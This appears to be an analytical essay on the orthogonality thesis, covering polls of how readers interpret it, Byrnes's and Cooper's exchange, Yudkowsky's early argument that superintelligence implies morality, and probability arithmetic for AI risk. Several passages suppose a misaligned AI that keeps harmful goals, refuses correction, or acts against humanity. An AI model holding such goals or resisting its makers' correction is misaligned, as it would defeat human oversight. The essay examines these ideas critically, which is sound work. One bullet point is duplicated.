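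Academic writers do something similar. Betz (2017) and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) both merged the possibility claim with the independence claim. Betz was setting out the case for AI risk and the 2026 paper was attacking the thesis, so the confusion occurs on both sides. A bolder thesis makes AI sound more alarming to people who are worried about it and is also easier to refute.

Some critics mean a different kind of independence. In *orthogonality is expensive*, the researcher Beren Millidge describes the thesis as a common assumption that an AI's goals and its core intelligence are orthogonal or cleanly separable. This is a claim about how the system works inside, and it suggests that engineers could replace one set of goals with another. The separability claim could be false of every neural network while the possibility claim remained true, because a network whose goals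 and abilities couldn't be separated could still have very strange goals.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more careful, and objects to what he calls the practical version of the thesis, because anyone who accepted it could no longer regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. His objection concerns whether learning tends to make people better, so it counts against the independence claim. By adding "practical", he avoids suggesting that a brilliant but cruel agent is impossible.

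*What is the orthogonality thesis?*, another introduction, published by the educational site AISafety.info, warns against treating the thesis as a forecast. A footnote says that even Yudkowsky's tractability version implies nothing about which systems people will try to build or which will end up existing. It adds that people have sometimes taken the thesis to mean that a real design process is "equally likely to end up with any set of goals", and rejects that reading.

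The people who wrote this correction want the public to take AI risk seriously, so it is hard to accuse them of taking advantage of the confusion. The correction also supports part of Cooper's case, since they would have had little reason to write the footnote if nobody misread the thesis. They say plainly in the main text that the thesis doesn't make misalignment likely, so readers who skip the footnotes will still see it.

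LessWrong users disagree about what "orthogonality thesis" means on the site. In one discussion, a critic said that people there in practice use it to mean that an intelligence would probably jump to arbitrary values, whatever values it started with. The other person accepted the thesis as almost certainly true, but said that it isn't about likelihood and is such weak evidence that it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of AI risk.

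### Cooper's two polls

Cooper tried to measure the confusion by asking people what the orthogonality thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose "there is no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals". Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom argued. Cooper reworded the poll, and 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility. But early in the second poll, a commenter said the statistical reading was clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

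| | Original poll | Reworded poll |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 16 | 13 |
| Most popular reading | No relationship, or an extremely weak one (14) | Theoretical possibility (10) |
| Main problem | "No relationship" could mean no logical implication | An early comment called one reading clearly false |

Both samples are tiny. If the original 16 had been a random sample of people who know the thesis, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing that answer would be about 64% to 97%. In the reworded poll, at most three of the 13 chose a stronger reading than possibility, which gives an interval of about 8% to 50%. People who answer an online poll aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

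The gap between the results is too large to blame on the small number of respondents alone. If both groups had been random samples of the same population, and neither the wording nor the comment had affected the answers, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times. Something about the polls probably changed the answers. It could have been the wording, the comment or who took part, but nobody can tell which from only these two results. Averaging them would be pointless because they may not have measured the same thing.

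Byrnes also noticed that both polls left out programmers' efforts to build AIs with good goals. He saw roughly no relationship between intelligence and goals across all possible algorithms, so he might well have chosen the popular answer in the original poll. Cooper would then have counted him as holding the independence reading, even though he doubted that programmers would produce an AI with a random goal.

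A respondent could also think that the thesis asserts independence and reject it for that reason, as some of its critics do. The polls covered only what the thesis implies, not whether it is true or what AI will be like. Cooper's best guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as asserting independence, so the confusion could affect a minority or a large majority of them.

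### Byrnes's reply and the readers who disagreed

Byrnes doubted that the confusion was common. He saw a difference between treating the thesis as "one little ingredient" in the case for AI safety and treating it as *the* reason to work on AI safety, and he couldn't recall anyone doing the latter. He conceded that somebody had probably inferred from the thesis that alignment is difficult, since "people say all kinds of things", but he called that argument wrong and thought Cooper was overstating its popularity among experts.

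He then went through the best-known popular authors and presenters, who give other arguments in addition to the thesis or instead of it:

- Brian Christian, Stuart Russell and Bostrom discuss Goodhart's law, instrumental convergence or both. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it.
- Ajeya Cotra writes about inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers were training it to pursue.
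- Sam Harris talks about arms races and about how easily an outcome could go wrong if an AI had almost, but not quite, the right values.
- Sam Harris talks about arms races and about how easily an outcome could go wrong if an AI had almost, but not quite, the right values.
- Toby Ord uses the second species argument. Humans control the fate of gorillas because we are more intelligent than they are, and we could end up in the gorillas' position if we built something more intelligent than us.

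Byrnes added that people far outside the field have never heard of the orthogonality thesis. If many people thought it was the whole argument for AI risk, he didn't know where they could have got the idea.

This is a good defence of the authors he lists. If Russell gives a separate reason to expect harmful goals, he isn't passing off a possibility as a forecast, whatever his readers make of the book. But Cooper answered that the essay made no claims about experts, and that few of them probably pay the thesis much attention. Cooper was worried about the non-experts who make up most of the effective altruism movement. They decide where to donate, and some make grants, give careers advice or decide whether to become experts themselves. We can't tell what these people remember from a list of what popular authors argue, because they may have heard the line about orthogonal axes many times without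 reading any of the books.

Several readers then described their own beliefs. One had believed, until reading Cooper's essay, that the thesis was "the main reason why researchers are concerned," which is almost exactly the opinion that Byrnes couldn't recall hearing. Another, who had talked to Cooper before the essay appeared, hadn't held that opinion but had never distinguished the idea that no known law connects intelligence to motivation from the idea that the correlation between them is close to zero. If asked what the thesis meant, this reader would probably have given the first idea. But the second had been "rattling around" in the background, because the word "orthogonality" suggested vectors at right angles.

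That second account is plausible, and it would explain why poll results depend so much on wording. A person can give the correct definition when asked and still have a vaguer, stronger idea in mind when judging how dangerous AI is. Such a person would appear to others to be switching between a motte and a bailey, but might never have noticed that there were two claims.

Another reader praised Cooper for separating what is possible from how intelligence and goals are actually related, and agreed that the thesis implies almost nothing about the actual relationship. The reader then proposed to estimate the chance of alignment by starting from a random point in the space of possible goals, expected the answer to be extremely low, and planned to adjust it for evidence. This reader no longer drew the prediction from the thesis but kept the counting argument, so correcting people about what "orthogonality"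 means may do little to change what they expect.

Other readers had always taken the thesis as a modest claim. One treated it as an answer to people who say that smarter people tend to be nicer, so a superintelligence would be very nice. This reader worried about AI because of instrumental convergence and the chance that many advanced AIs would fail to cooperate. Neither concern depended on which version of the thesis was true. Another reader had heard Cooper's point many times and thought that public materials often fail to reflect what people in the field say to one another. If so, Byrnes and Cooper could both be right, Byrnes about the people he knows and Cooper about everyone else.

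### How to test what readers believe

A better survey would leave the word "orthogonality" out of its main questions. It would ask whether a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could exist. Separately, it would ask how likely the first superintelligent systems are to have goals harmful to people, given that their developers are trying to avoid this. Respondents would answer the second question with a percentage and write down their reasons before anyone mentioned the thesis. Byrnes suggested that people would give different answers about intelligence in the abstract and about the algorithms programmers will create, so the survey should ask about both and make clear which one each question covers.

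The respondents should be the non-experts Cooper had in mind, such as donors and people taking introductory courses, and they shouldn't see anyone else's answers or comments before responding. Researchers would need a random sample of about 385 people to estimate the share who hold a given view to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

A survey like this could show that people who interpret the thesis as independence also give higher estimates of danger, but not that the interpretation caused the estimates. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts: Bostrom's sentence about orthogonal axes, the same idea in plain words (intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals), Bostrom's sentence with AISafety.info's warning attached, or something unrelated. If the word "orthogonal" raises the estimates, people who read Bostrom's sentence alone should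 give higher estimates than those who read the plain version or the version with the warning.

Researchers would have to separate out respondents who start out believing that intelligence always brings benevolence, because those who give up that belief have good reason to raise their estimates of the danger. Evidence of a mistake would come from people who already accepted that a superintelligence might not be benevolent, and who raised their estimates anyway after reading a sentence that contained nothing new to them.

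Even this would only detect a misunderstanding. A motte-and-bailey also requires a retreat and a return, so the researchers would have to challenge people who cited the thesis as their reason for a high estimate, then question them again later. Someone would be doing what Cooper describes if they conceded that the thesis shows only what is possible, offered no other reason for their estimate, and a week later gave the same estimate and cited the thesis for it again.

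## What does the possibility claim achieve if it is all that is defended?

Proponents can answer the motte-and-bailey charge by giving up the baileys. They can say that they never meant the orthogonality thesis as a forecast and use it only to stop people from inferring that an AI will be good because it is very intelligent. Anyone who gives up that inference has to find out what an AI's goals will be in some other way, such as by studying how its developers train it. Used this way, the thesis helps people who were making the inference and does very little for anyone else. The young Yudkowsky made this inference, and Bostrom was already arguing with him about it in 1998.

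### The inference it blocks

Together, Yudkowsky's two uses for the thesis in Arbital's article give developers a reason to work on an AI's goals. The work could succeed, because a nice AI is possible, and developers can't skip it, because an AI they get wrong won't become nice by itself.

Arbital uses a story about Gandhi to explain why an AI built with the wrong goals might keep them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that people would die and he doesn't want that. A paperclip maximizer would usually refuse to become kind for the same reason, as Häggström argued against Müller and Cannon.

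Someone might try to save the inference by refusing to call a machine intelligent unless its goals are reasonable. Arbital replies that a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful whatever we call it.

In *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, Armstrong (2012) argued that anyone who thinks every superintelligence inevitably arrives at the true morality must also accept that its creators can't control it, because they can do nothing to stop it from getting there. One reader thought this was close to a tautology, since the makers of a perfect question-answering machine can't change its answers without breaking it either, and nobody finds that alarming. Another replied that nobody could build a working AI that thinks 1 + 1 = 3, but that people can put correct arithmetic to very different uses. For example, the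 software that lets a robot map its surroundings and track its position works equally well in a machine that rescues people and in one that hunts them. Armstrong called his argument "kinda neat" and didn't claim that it was strong.

The orthogonality thesis rules out an AI that is sure to work out what is right however its makers built it. People sometimes suppose it rules out more, but it is compatible with an AI that works out what is right because its makers trained it to. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. The other person in the discussion worried that an AI that reasoned about morality as people do might reach wild conclusions, such as that it should fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. That may be a good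 reason to distrust the method, but it comes from the history of moral philosophy, not from the orthogonality thesis.

The same commenter pointed out that possible minds differ in more than intelligence and goals. Some have goals that drift, some have no lasting goals, and some accept correction. Even if a botched AI wouldn't correct itself, it might let its makers correct it. Yudkowsky thinks that developers have to get a superintelligence right the first time, and he needs further premises to show that they won't build one of these more forgiving kinds. The defender answered that some people will want AIs that pursue goals in the world, and that a few such people are enough to create a danger. This is a plausible claim about people, but again it isn't part of the thesis.

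### Necessary but not sufficient

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a more careful version of the reply, in response to Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments for AI risk. The commenter argued that the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and eventual rapid progress are essential to any argument for AI risk, but that each needs more detail. For the orthogonality thesis, we would need to know that it applies to the way people actually develop AI. The commenter compared the early arguments to the beginnings of a new science, in which a vague picture comes first and the details follow. On this view, the only mistake was to treat the vague picture as the whole argument.

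Garfinkel replied that he didn't think the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence was wrong. He thought they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk, and that many presentations had treated them as if they nearly were. So he and the commenter agreed about the logic but disagreed about how much the mistake should reduce people's trust in long conceptual arguments about AI.

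An argument for AI risk needs only that some harmful goals are compatible with high intelligence. The thesis says that almost all goals are, so "essential" is too strong a word for it. If every superintelligence valued intelligence above everything and cared nothing for people, the thesis would be false, and we would be in more danger than if it were true. Christiano (2015) made a similar point in a comment on Arbital, writing that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". If some goal turned out to be unavailable to a powerful AI, he thought it was much more likely to be human values than paperclips.

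The argument needs the premise that a superintelligence would not inevitably be benevolent. Some dangers would remain even if that premise were false. One of Armstrong's readers observed that a superintelligence could destroy the earth before it finished working out the true morality. Another suggested that a paperclip maximizer which foresaw that greater intelligence would make it moral could stop improving itself just before that point. Someone objected that it would need to know in advance where that point was.

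### Yudkowsky's early argument

In 2023 a LessWrong user responded to Belrose's argument that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible. Without the thesis, the user wrote, a person might think that the way to improve the world is to rush to build an AI, which would work out the meaning of life and then achieve it. The user gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of someone who had needed the thesis, because he had once made an argument like this and later talked himself out of it.

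The joke is fairly accurate. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, told his readers that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He had already set out the reasoning on a mailing list in December 1998. It starts with a mind that has no goals at all, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Either nothing has any value or at least one goal does.
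2. If nothing has any value, it makes no difference what anyone does, so we can ignore that case when we choose.
3. We don't know which goals have value, and a superintelligence is the best way to find out.
4. A superintelligence would try to find the correct values and would act on them.
5. So creating a superintelligence is worthwhile.

Step 2 can be written as a comparison between two actions, A and B. Let u be the probability that something has value, and let V(A) and V(B) be how good each action would be in that case:

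advantage of A over B = u × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − u) × 0

As long as u is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action ranks highest. But the formula doesn't determine whether creating a superintelligence is better than not creating one, so Yudkowsky needed steps 3 and 4.

The possibility claim contradicts step 4. If a superintelligence can have almost any final goal, then it need not look for the correct values or act on them if it finds them. The LessWrong user added that nothing in the argument prevents "the meaning of life" from being paperclips. Someone could use the same steps to argue for building a superintelligence to turn the world into paperclips. That conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the steps. The author of a different post still believes the old argument and was looking for allies, and a reader of that post asked why a mind with no goals would bother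 to carry out the calculation.

Yudkowsky (1998) compared having the wrong goal to having a hallucination, because he thought that goals correspond to something real in the way that sights correspond to physical objects. Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky on the mailing list a few days later. He was "not at all certain" that superintelligence implies morality, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but that it might not be motivated to act accordingly. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences.

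Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers, not to give it a particular set of them. He also warned that an AI ordered to preserve human life might keep people alive for ever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. His example is very similar to the perverse instantiations that Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence*, but Yudkowsky used it as a reason not to give an AI any values at all.

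In his answer the next day, Bostrom (1998) said that a superintelligence could work out what our moral terms mean and how we intended to apply them. People would therefore have to define a moral system that valued their survival and give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by" it. He proposed safeguards, such as a clause that let people overrule the other laws by democratic vote. So fourteen years before his paper on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom was already using the gap between knowing what is good and wanting it as a reason to work on an AI's goals, and he had a real opponent in Yudkowsky.

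It is less clear that Yudkowsky denied the possibility claim outright. He came closest in February 1999, when he told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals, "totally independent of what goals they start with" (Yudkowsky 1999). He said he had derived this as a formal result for any goal system that uses a certain kind of logic. But he was more cautious in the details, writing that goals an AI reasoned its way to could conflict with the ones its makers had installed, and worrying that the conflict might drive it insane. In December he had written that he hoped and prayed an AI's reasoning would lead to the correct answers, because otherwise he had no idea where it would end up. He saw no way to find out whether superintelligences would be bound by morality "short of trying it". These statements suggest that he strongly expected an AI to become moral and was willing to risk the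 world on it, but could imagine being wrong.

The young Yudkowsky did not promise that a moral superintelligence would be good for people. He thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans, and Bostrom protested that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper distinguishes benign AI, which does what is morally best, from AI that is friendly to humans. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be benign but left open whether it would be friendly.

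Yudkowsky described his change of mind years later. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls thinking that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality", because he had used his own intelligence to construct his code of ethics. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument about the meaning of life and rejects it. He says he had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind is what people mean by "right". He warns that he doesn't trust his memory of what he used to think, but the old messages support most of what he remembers. He gave the argument up gradually. In January 2002, he was still recommending the *Frequently Asked Questions* to a newcomer as a good place to start, though he called it "a bit obsolete".

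Some readers of the reply to Belrose weren't convinced that the episode vindicated the thesis. One correctly said that there are other ways to reject the old argument. For example, anyone who thinks there are no objective values to discover can reject it. The same reader thought the thesis could equally well encourage someone to charge ahead with building AI. If an AI can have any goal, we "just" need to give it a good one, and the thesis doesn't imply that this is difficult. Another reader called the thesis useless "outside of history", because it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from zero to one. The user who had defended it accepted that hardly anyone on LessWrong would now make the young Yudkowsky's argument, and credited the thesis for this. The user argued that it is still worth citing because it leads people to ask better questions, such as what we want an AI to do and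 how it will come to have that goal.

### Who denies the possibility claim?

If nearly everyone in the audience already accepts the possibility claim, defending it achieves nothing. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post. After quoting Bostrom's footnote about logical possibility, he asked, "But then who are they arguing against?" He asked whether any AI researcher thinks that builders with unlimited intelligence and computing power couldn't create AIs with diverse goals, and mentioned one sceptical researcher, Pei Wang, who did not hold that view.

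The critic who saw no point in putting the thesis to Caplan made much the same complaint under *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. A defender of the thesis answered that many people expect things to go well by default, and think that we will muddle through, that we could reason with an AI and persuade it to be good, or that we could easily switch it off.

The possibility claim answers only some of the people who dismiss AI risk. It is a fair reply to someone who thinks that any intelligent being will listen to moral reasons, but not to someone who expects developers to notice a fault and switch the machine off. Whether developers would succeed depends on how capable the machine is and how carefully people watch it.

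Armstrong had philosophers in mind. *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, his request for arguments to use in his paper, asks readers to imagine that they are trying to convince "a conservative philosopher who's caught a bad case of moral realism". Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. One of his readers reconstructed how such a philosopher might reason:

- Morality is what one ought to do, so anyone who is right about morality, and doesn't suffer from weakness of will, does the moral thing.
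- A superintelligence will be better than us at learning facts, including moral ones, and perhaps at overcoming weakness of will.
- It will therefore behave more morally than we do, and will eventually arrive at the true morality.

The reader thought this was a common view among moral realists. Armstrong said he knew quite a few philosophers who believed both that a superintelligence would arrive at the true morality and that people could control it. He declined to name them, so his readers can't check whether these philosophers thought a wicked superintelligence was impossible or only unlikely.

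A blogger who argued against the orthogonality thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum seems to be the kind of opponent Wei Dai was asking for. He quotes Bostrom's definition and says he is only about 50% confident that it is true. He is about 85% confident in moral realism, and he thinks that a mind vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would discover moral truths as it would mathematical ones. He argues that such a mind, if it were rational, would then pursue what it knew to be worth pursuing.

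He gives little weight to the fact that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. We can also imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we should still expect a superintelligent AI to accept evolution. He sees no more reason to expect an AI to be rational about means but not ends than to expect one to be rational about every object except black holes.

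This is a good argument against anyone who treats an imaginable AI as a likely one. But the blogger says that an AI skilled only at achieving its goals is possible, though not the most likely outcome. He also agrees with a reader that someone could "in theory" be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, as in Parfit's example, and claims only that a very rational person would not be. Bostrom's "intelligence" means only skill at achieving goals, so the blogger has accepted the possibility claim. His 50% is really about how superintelligent AIs would turn out. By quoting Bostrom's definition at the top, he makes the same slip as the people Cooper criticises, in the opposite direction.

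The best reply to the blogger in the comments accepts moral realism. It distinguishes following good procedures, such as weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from responding correctly to what matters. It compares the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent outlook. Reasoning moves a mind along the strands towards the nearest centre. If the true outlook looks no different from the coherent false ones, a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it, however well it reasons. The blogger answered that reasoning lets us grasp deep new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs we have. Neither could settle this by appealing to the orthogonality thesis, because they disagreed about what intelligence involves.

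Aaronson, whom the blogger quotes, concedes that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use its learning to question its goal of making paperclips. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." His evidence is about human beings. He says that the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate people who resented their better colleagues, and that the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were rare exceptions. This is about as weak as evidence for a correlation between intellect and decency as Armstrong's list of scientists was as evidence against one, since both men chose their own examples. But Aaronson needs only a correlation to reject the practical version of the thesis, and the possibility claim is no argument against him.

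Other people reject the thesis without expecting benevolence. One LessWrong commenter called the idea that intelligent minds naturally discover a hidden universal morality "bunk", but thought it just as naive to treat goals and intelligence as unrelated in any design that people could build. Another person, asked about the risks of their own project, rejected the idea of combining a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. They expected that a machine with a compulsion to make paperclips would put that compulsion on hold while it developed new technologies. A paperclip maximizer might well do the same, as a means to more paperclips.

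Few people in these discussions deny the possibility claim outright. Müller and Cannon come close, and so does the author who wants to revive Yudkowsky's old argument. Many more people expect that, in practice, intelligence will bring some decency with it. Changing their minds requires evidence about the kind of AI that developers will build.

### What accepting it does to an estimate of risk

A simple calculation shows how much the possibility claim can change someone's mind. Let q be a person's credence in inevitable benevolence, meaning how probable they think it is that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to have good goals. Let r be the chance they give to harmful goals if that view is false. Then:

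P(harmful goals) = (1 − q) × r

Someone who becomes certain of the possibility claim must set q to zero, because one possible counterexample refutes inevitable benevolence. Suppose that r is 0.2:

| Credence in inevitable benevolence (q) | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.196 | 0.20 |

The person in the top row has learned something very important and the person in the bottom row almost nothing. Caplan, who agreed at once that AIs are not automatically nice, belongs in or below the bottom row. In every row the estimate rises to r, and the thesis never changes r. If r were one in a thousand, even someone who had been certain that AIs would inevitably be benevolent would end up at one in a thousand.

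The blogger used the same arithmetic in the other direction. He suggested that someone who was 99% sure AI will kill everyone, and who came to find his philosophical views plausible, should be only about 50% sure. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.99, the formula gives 0.495. But his own doubt is about how AIs would turn out in practice, which belongs in r, so proving the possibility claim to him need not change his estimate.

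The formula assumes that nothing goes wrong if inevitable benevolence is true, although an AI might do great harm on its way to becoming good, and a perfectly moral one might decide, as the young Yudkowsky allowed, that people should not survive. The formula also assumes that q and r are unrelated. Someone who believes that intelligence brings moral insight will probably have a high q and a low r for the same reason. They can reasonably give up the claim that intelligence always leads to benevolence and still hold that it nearly always does. If such a person starts with q at 0.5 and r at 0.05, accepting the possibility claim raises their estimate from 0.025 to 0.05, which is still far below 0.20.

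Christiano's remark about bad news points to another gap. The thesis could be false because every superintelligence would end up with harmful goals, however its makers built it. If s is a person's credence in that, the formula becomes:

P(harmful goals) = s + (1 − q − s) × r

Accepting the orthogonality thesis now means setting both q and s to zero. With r at 0.2, this raises the estimate only if q is more than four times as large as s. Someone who gave inevitable benevolence a 2% chance and inevitable harm a 1% chance would start at 0.204, and accepting the thesis would lower the estimate slightly, to 0.20. This decrease fits the more hopeful of Yudkowsky's two uses for the thesis, since anyone who feared that a nice AI was impossible should be reassured to learn that it isn't.

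Sometimes we can decide what to do without knowing r. In early 1999 Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that people should give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value. He argued that if there is an objective morality and superintelligences are bound to discover it, they will replace any mistaken values they started with, so the precaution does no harm. Otherwise, those starting values may protect us. The precaution is therefore worth taking for any q below one, provided it has no downside. Yudkowsky accepted the proposal as a reasonable outcome of the debate, though he still worried that starting values might drive an AI insane, which would be a downside.

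The size of r matters once a precaution is expensive. A research programme that halved r would lower the probability of harmful goals by (1 − q) × r / 2. If q is zero, that reduction is 0.1 when r is 0.2, but only 0.0005 when r is 0.001. Cooper was writing for people who have to choose between AI safety and other causes. Most of them probably already think q is low, so they need an argument about r from AI safety advocates.

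## Is Yudkowsky's stronger version a middle position?

Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version of the possibility claim, the tractability version, which says that building or running an agent with a given goal need be no harder than pursuing that goal. Cooper doesn't include it among the three claims in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. It is a middle position in that a reasonable person could deny it even though it isn't a forecast. But it compares possible designs, so we can't infer from it which ones people will build.

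### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital begins with an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble earning the money. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, and look for one that produced a lot. We would also remember to eat, because we could see that staying alive helps us make more paperclips.

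The reasoning we would use to make paperclips for the alien's pay could also guide an agent that makes them because it wants them. The possibility claim is that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. The tractability version adds that the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unaware of some fact about itself. *What is the orthogonality thesis?* describes preferences as "no harder to embody than to calculate".

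Some goals are hopeless whoever pursues them. Nobody could earn the alien's money by making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. His claim is only that wanting adds nothing to the difficulty:

difficulty of an agent that wants G ≈ difficulty of working out how to achieve G for pay

Yudkowsky also makes an exception for goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. A LessWrong commenter suggested a similar case, an agent that fills the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal takes one line to state, but the agent would have to do a great deal of engineering while working around a false belief about arithmetic. The commenter didn't know whether anyone could design such an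 agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument with tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a person who must sell cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring, unless other work would also pay enough. A mind that takes whatever action leads to the most cubes has no reason to stop either. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, also in the supplement, they add that this mind isn't trapped. It could understand itself fully and rewrite itself freely, but would make only changes that led to more cubes.

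The person selling cubes has a good reason to do it, which becomes clearer the more they think about it, whereas the cube maximizer has no further reason. A critic might suspect that the maximizer could keep going only by not thinking about this.

### What would refute it

Yudkowsky accepts that if this suspicion is correct, the tractability version is false. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only if it failed to notice how pointless they are. That failure would limit its intelligence, and a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would outperform it. A weaker possibility claim might still be true, because the agent could be smarter than any human despite this limit.

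His claim also depends on how hard it is to keep a goal. A paid worker only has to know how to make paperclips, but an agent that wants them also has to ensure that it, and any successor it builds, will go on wanting them. If this proved especially hard for every goal except kindness to sapient life, Yudkowsky would count it as evidence against him. He could have avoided the risk by defining the difficulty of a goal to include the difficulty of keeping it, but then no discovery about minds could have proved him wrong. He refuses to do this, and says he means the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice" and not true by definition.

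No experiment has settled the matter. Yudkowsky relies on mathematical descriptions of agents that accept any goal, including some that can reason about their own future versions. As of early 2017, the most advanced designs needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> steps, a statement of size 10 would take about 10<sup>308</sup> steps. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all AIs to value sapient life must believe that researchers can make such designs efficient for kind agents but never for paperclip makers.

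That demand is fair to someone who believes benevolence is inevitable, but less fair to a critic who thinks only that some goals are harder to implement than others on a real computer. Christiano's doubt is of the second kind. He thinks a powerful AI might be able to keep only goals that refer directly to its sense data, because it couldn't properly supervise any others when it retrained parts of itself.

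### Would equal difficulty make harmful goals likely?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis does not imply anything about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular objective, and that every method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They think that current training favours complex, weird and unintended preferences, but they describe that claim as unrelated to the orthogonality thesis.

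Someone could still try to get a probability of harm from equal difficulty by adding an assumption about how an AI gets its goal, but the answer then depends almost entirely on that assumption. If developers choose a goal and install it accurately, harmful goals will be about as rare as developers who want them. If every possible goal is equally likely, as in the counting argument, harm is nearly certain. Both assumptions are compatible with all goals being equally difficult.

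In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor suggests a more interesting link. She reads the tractability version as a claim about the length of programs, and she thinks length affects how likely a program is. Suppose that chance picks the program, that the lengths needed for its intelligence and its goal simply add, and that each extra bit halves its probability. Then:

P(intelligence I and goal G) ∝ 2<sup>−(length of I + length of G)</sup> = 2<sup>−length of I</sup> × 2<sup>−length of G</sup>

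The probability is the product of one factor for intelligence and another for the goal, so we would learn nothing about what the AI wants from knowing how intelligent it is, which is the first half of the independence claim. The second half would follow if humane goals needed much longer programs than worthless ones, since a goal that needs 20 more bits is about a million times less likely.

So the tractability version can lead to the further bailey, but only with a premise that doesn't describe how anyone builds AI. The calculation is also fragile, because the lengths add up only roughly and an error of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. Taylor herself says that a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it, which is a reason to expect errors. For example, an AI that had learned from human writing what people want might need very little extra code to want the same things.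 The two lengths would then no longer simply add, and an AI's intelligence would be evidence about its goals.

If Yudkowsky's tractability version is right, a superintelligence doesn't need a damaged mind to pursue a worthless goal. Someone who accepts that such an AI could exist then has one less reason to expect it to be clumsy. This matters for how much harm the AI could do, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one.

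### Training data

Belrose objected to the tractability version, arguing that a lack of training data makes some goals harder to instil. She thought Yudkowsky ignored this because he still pictured AI as hand-written programs and "brains in boxes in basements". She also cited Hanson's argument that intelligence consists mostly of "content", and she considered this content far from neutral between values.

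The commenter she was answering agreed that current methods make it hard to get an AI to pursue some goals as competently as others, and that a goal is harder to instil if the available data doesn't specify it well. But the commenter thought that the tractability version is about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal at all, not how competently it does so.

This reply concedes too much. Yudkowsky's claim is about competence. He says that an agent that wants something can be at least as good at getting it as someone paid to get it. If the claim were only about trying, it would be hardly any stronger than the possibility claim.

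A better reply is that Belrose's objection could be about either of two kinds of missing data. The first is data about how to do a task. An AI that had never learned any metallurgy would be bad at making titanium cubes, but it would be just as bad at making them for money, so this is part of the difficulty of the goal. The second is data that would lead an AI to want cubes in the first place. Lacking that data is a real difficulty for developers, but it is consistent with the tractability version.

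Belrose's objection does count against the older wording on Arbital, which is about "creating" an agent. It also shows that the surviving claim, the tractability version, is of little use to a developer, because it leaves out how strongly training data influences a model's goals.

Another commenter wondered whether Belrose's point applied to AI in general, because AlphaZero needed only an algorithm, computing power and a simulation of the game. AlphaZero does show that skill needn't come from data that people have collected. But the rules of a game also define exactly what counts as winning, and nobody has a simulator that defines human flourishing that way.

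### Changing a machine's goal

In *orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes two things people might mean by orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that we can build an AI for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime, the subject of his post, means that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating.

A system with runtime orthogonality has three parts that engineers can replace separately. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function scores the predictions, and a planner picks the action with the best score. To give the system a new goal, an engineer only has to replace the reward function. But making these predictions at every step takes a huge amount of computation, so many systems learn directly which actions tend to earn rewards. They run much faster, but what they have learned for one reward may be useless for another. Some never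 learn facts that don't affect their reward. Full flexibility therefore takes more resources, because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal but might be needed for another.

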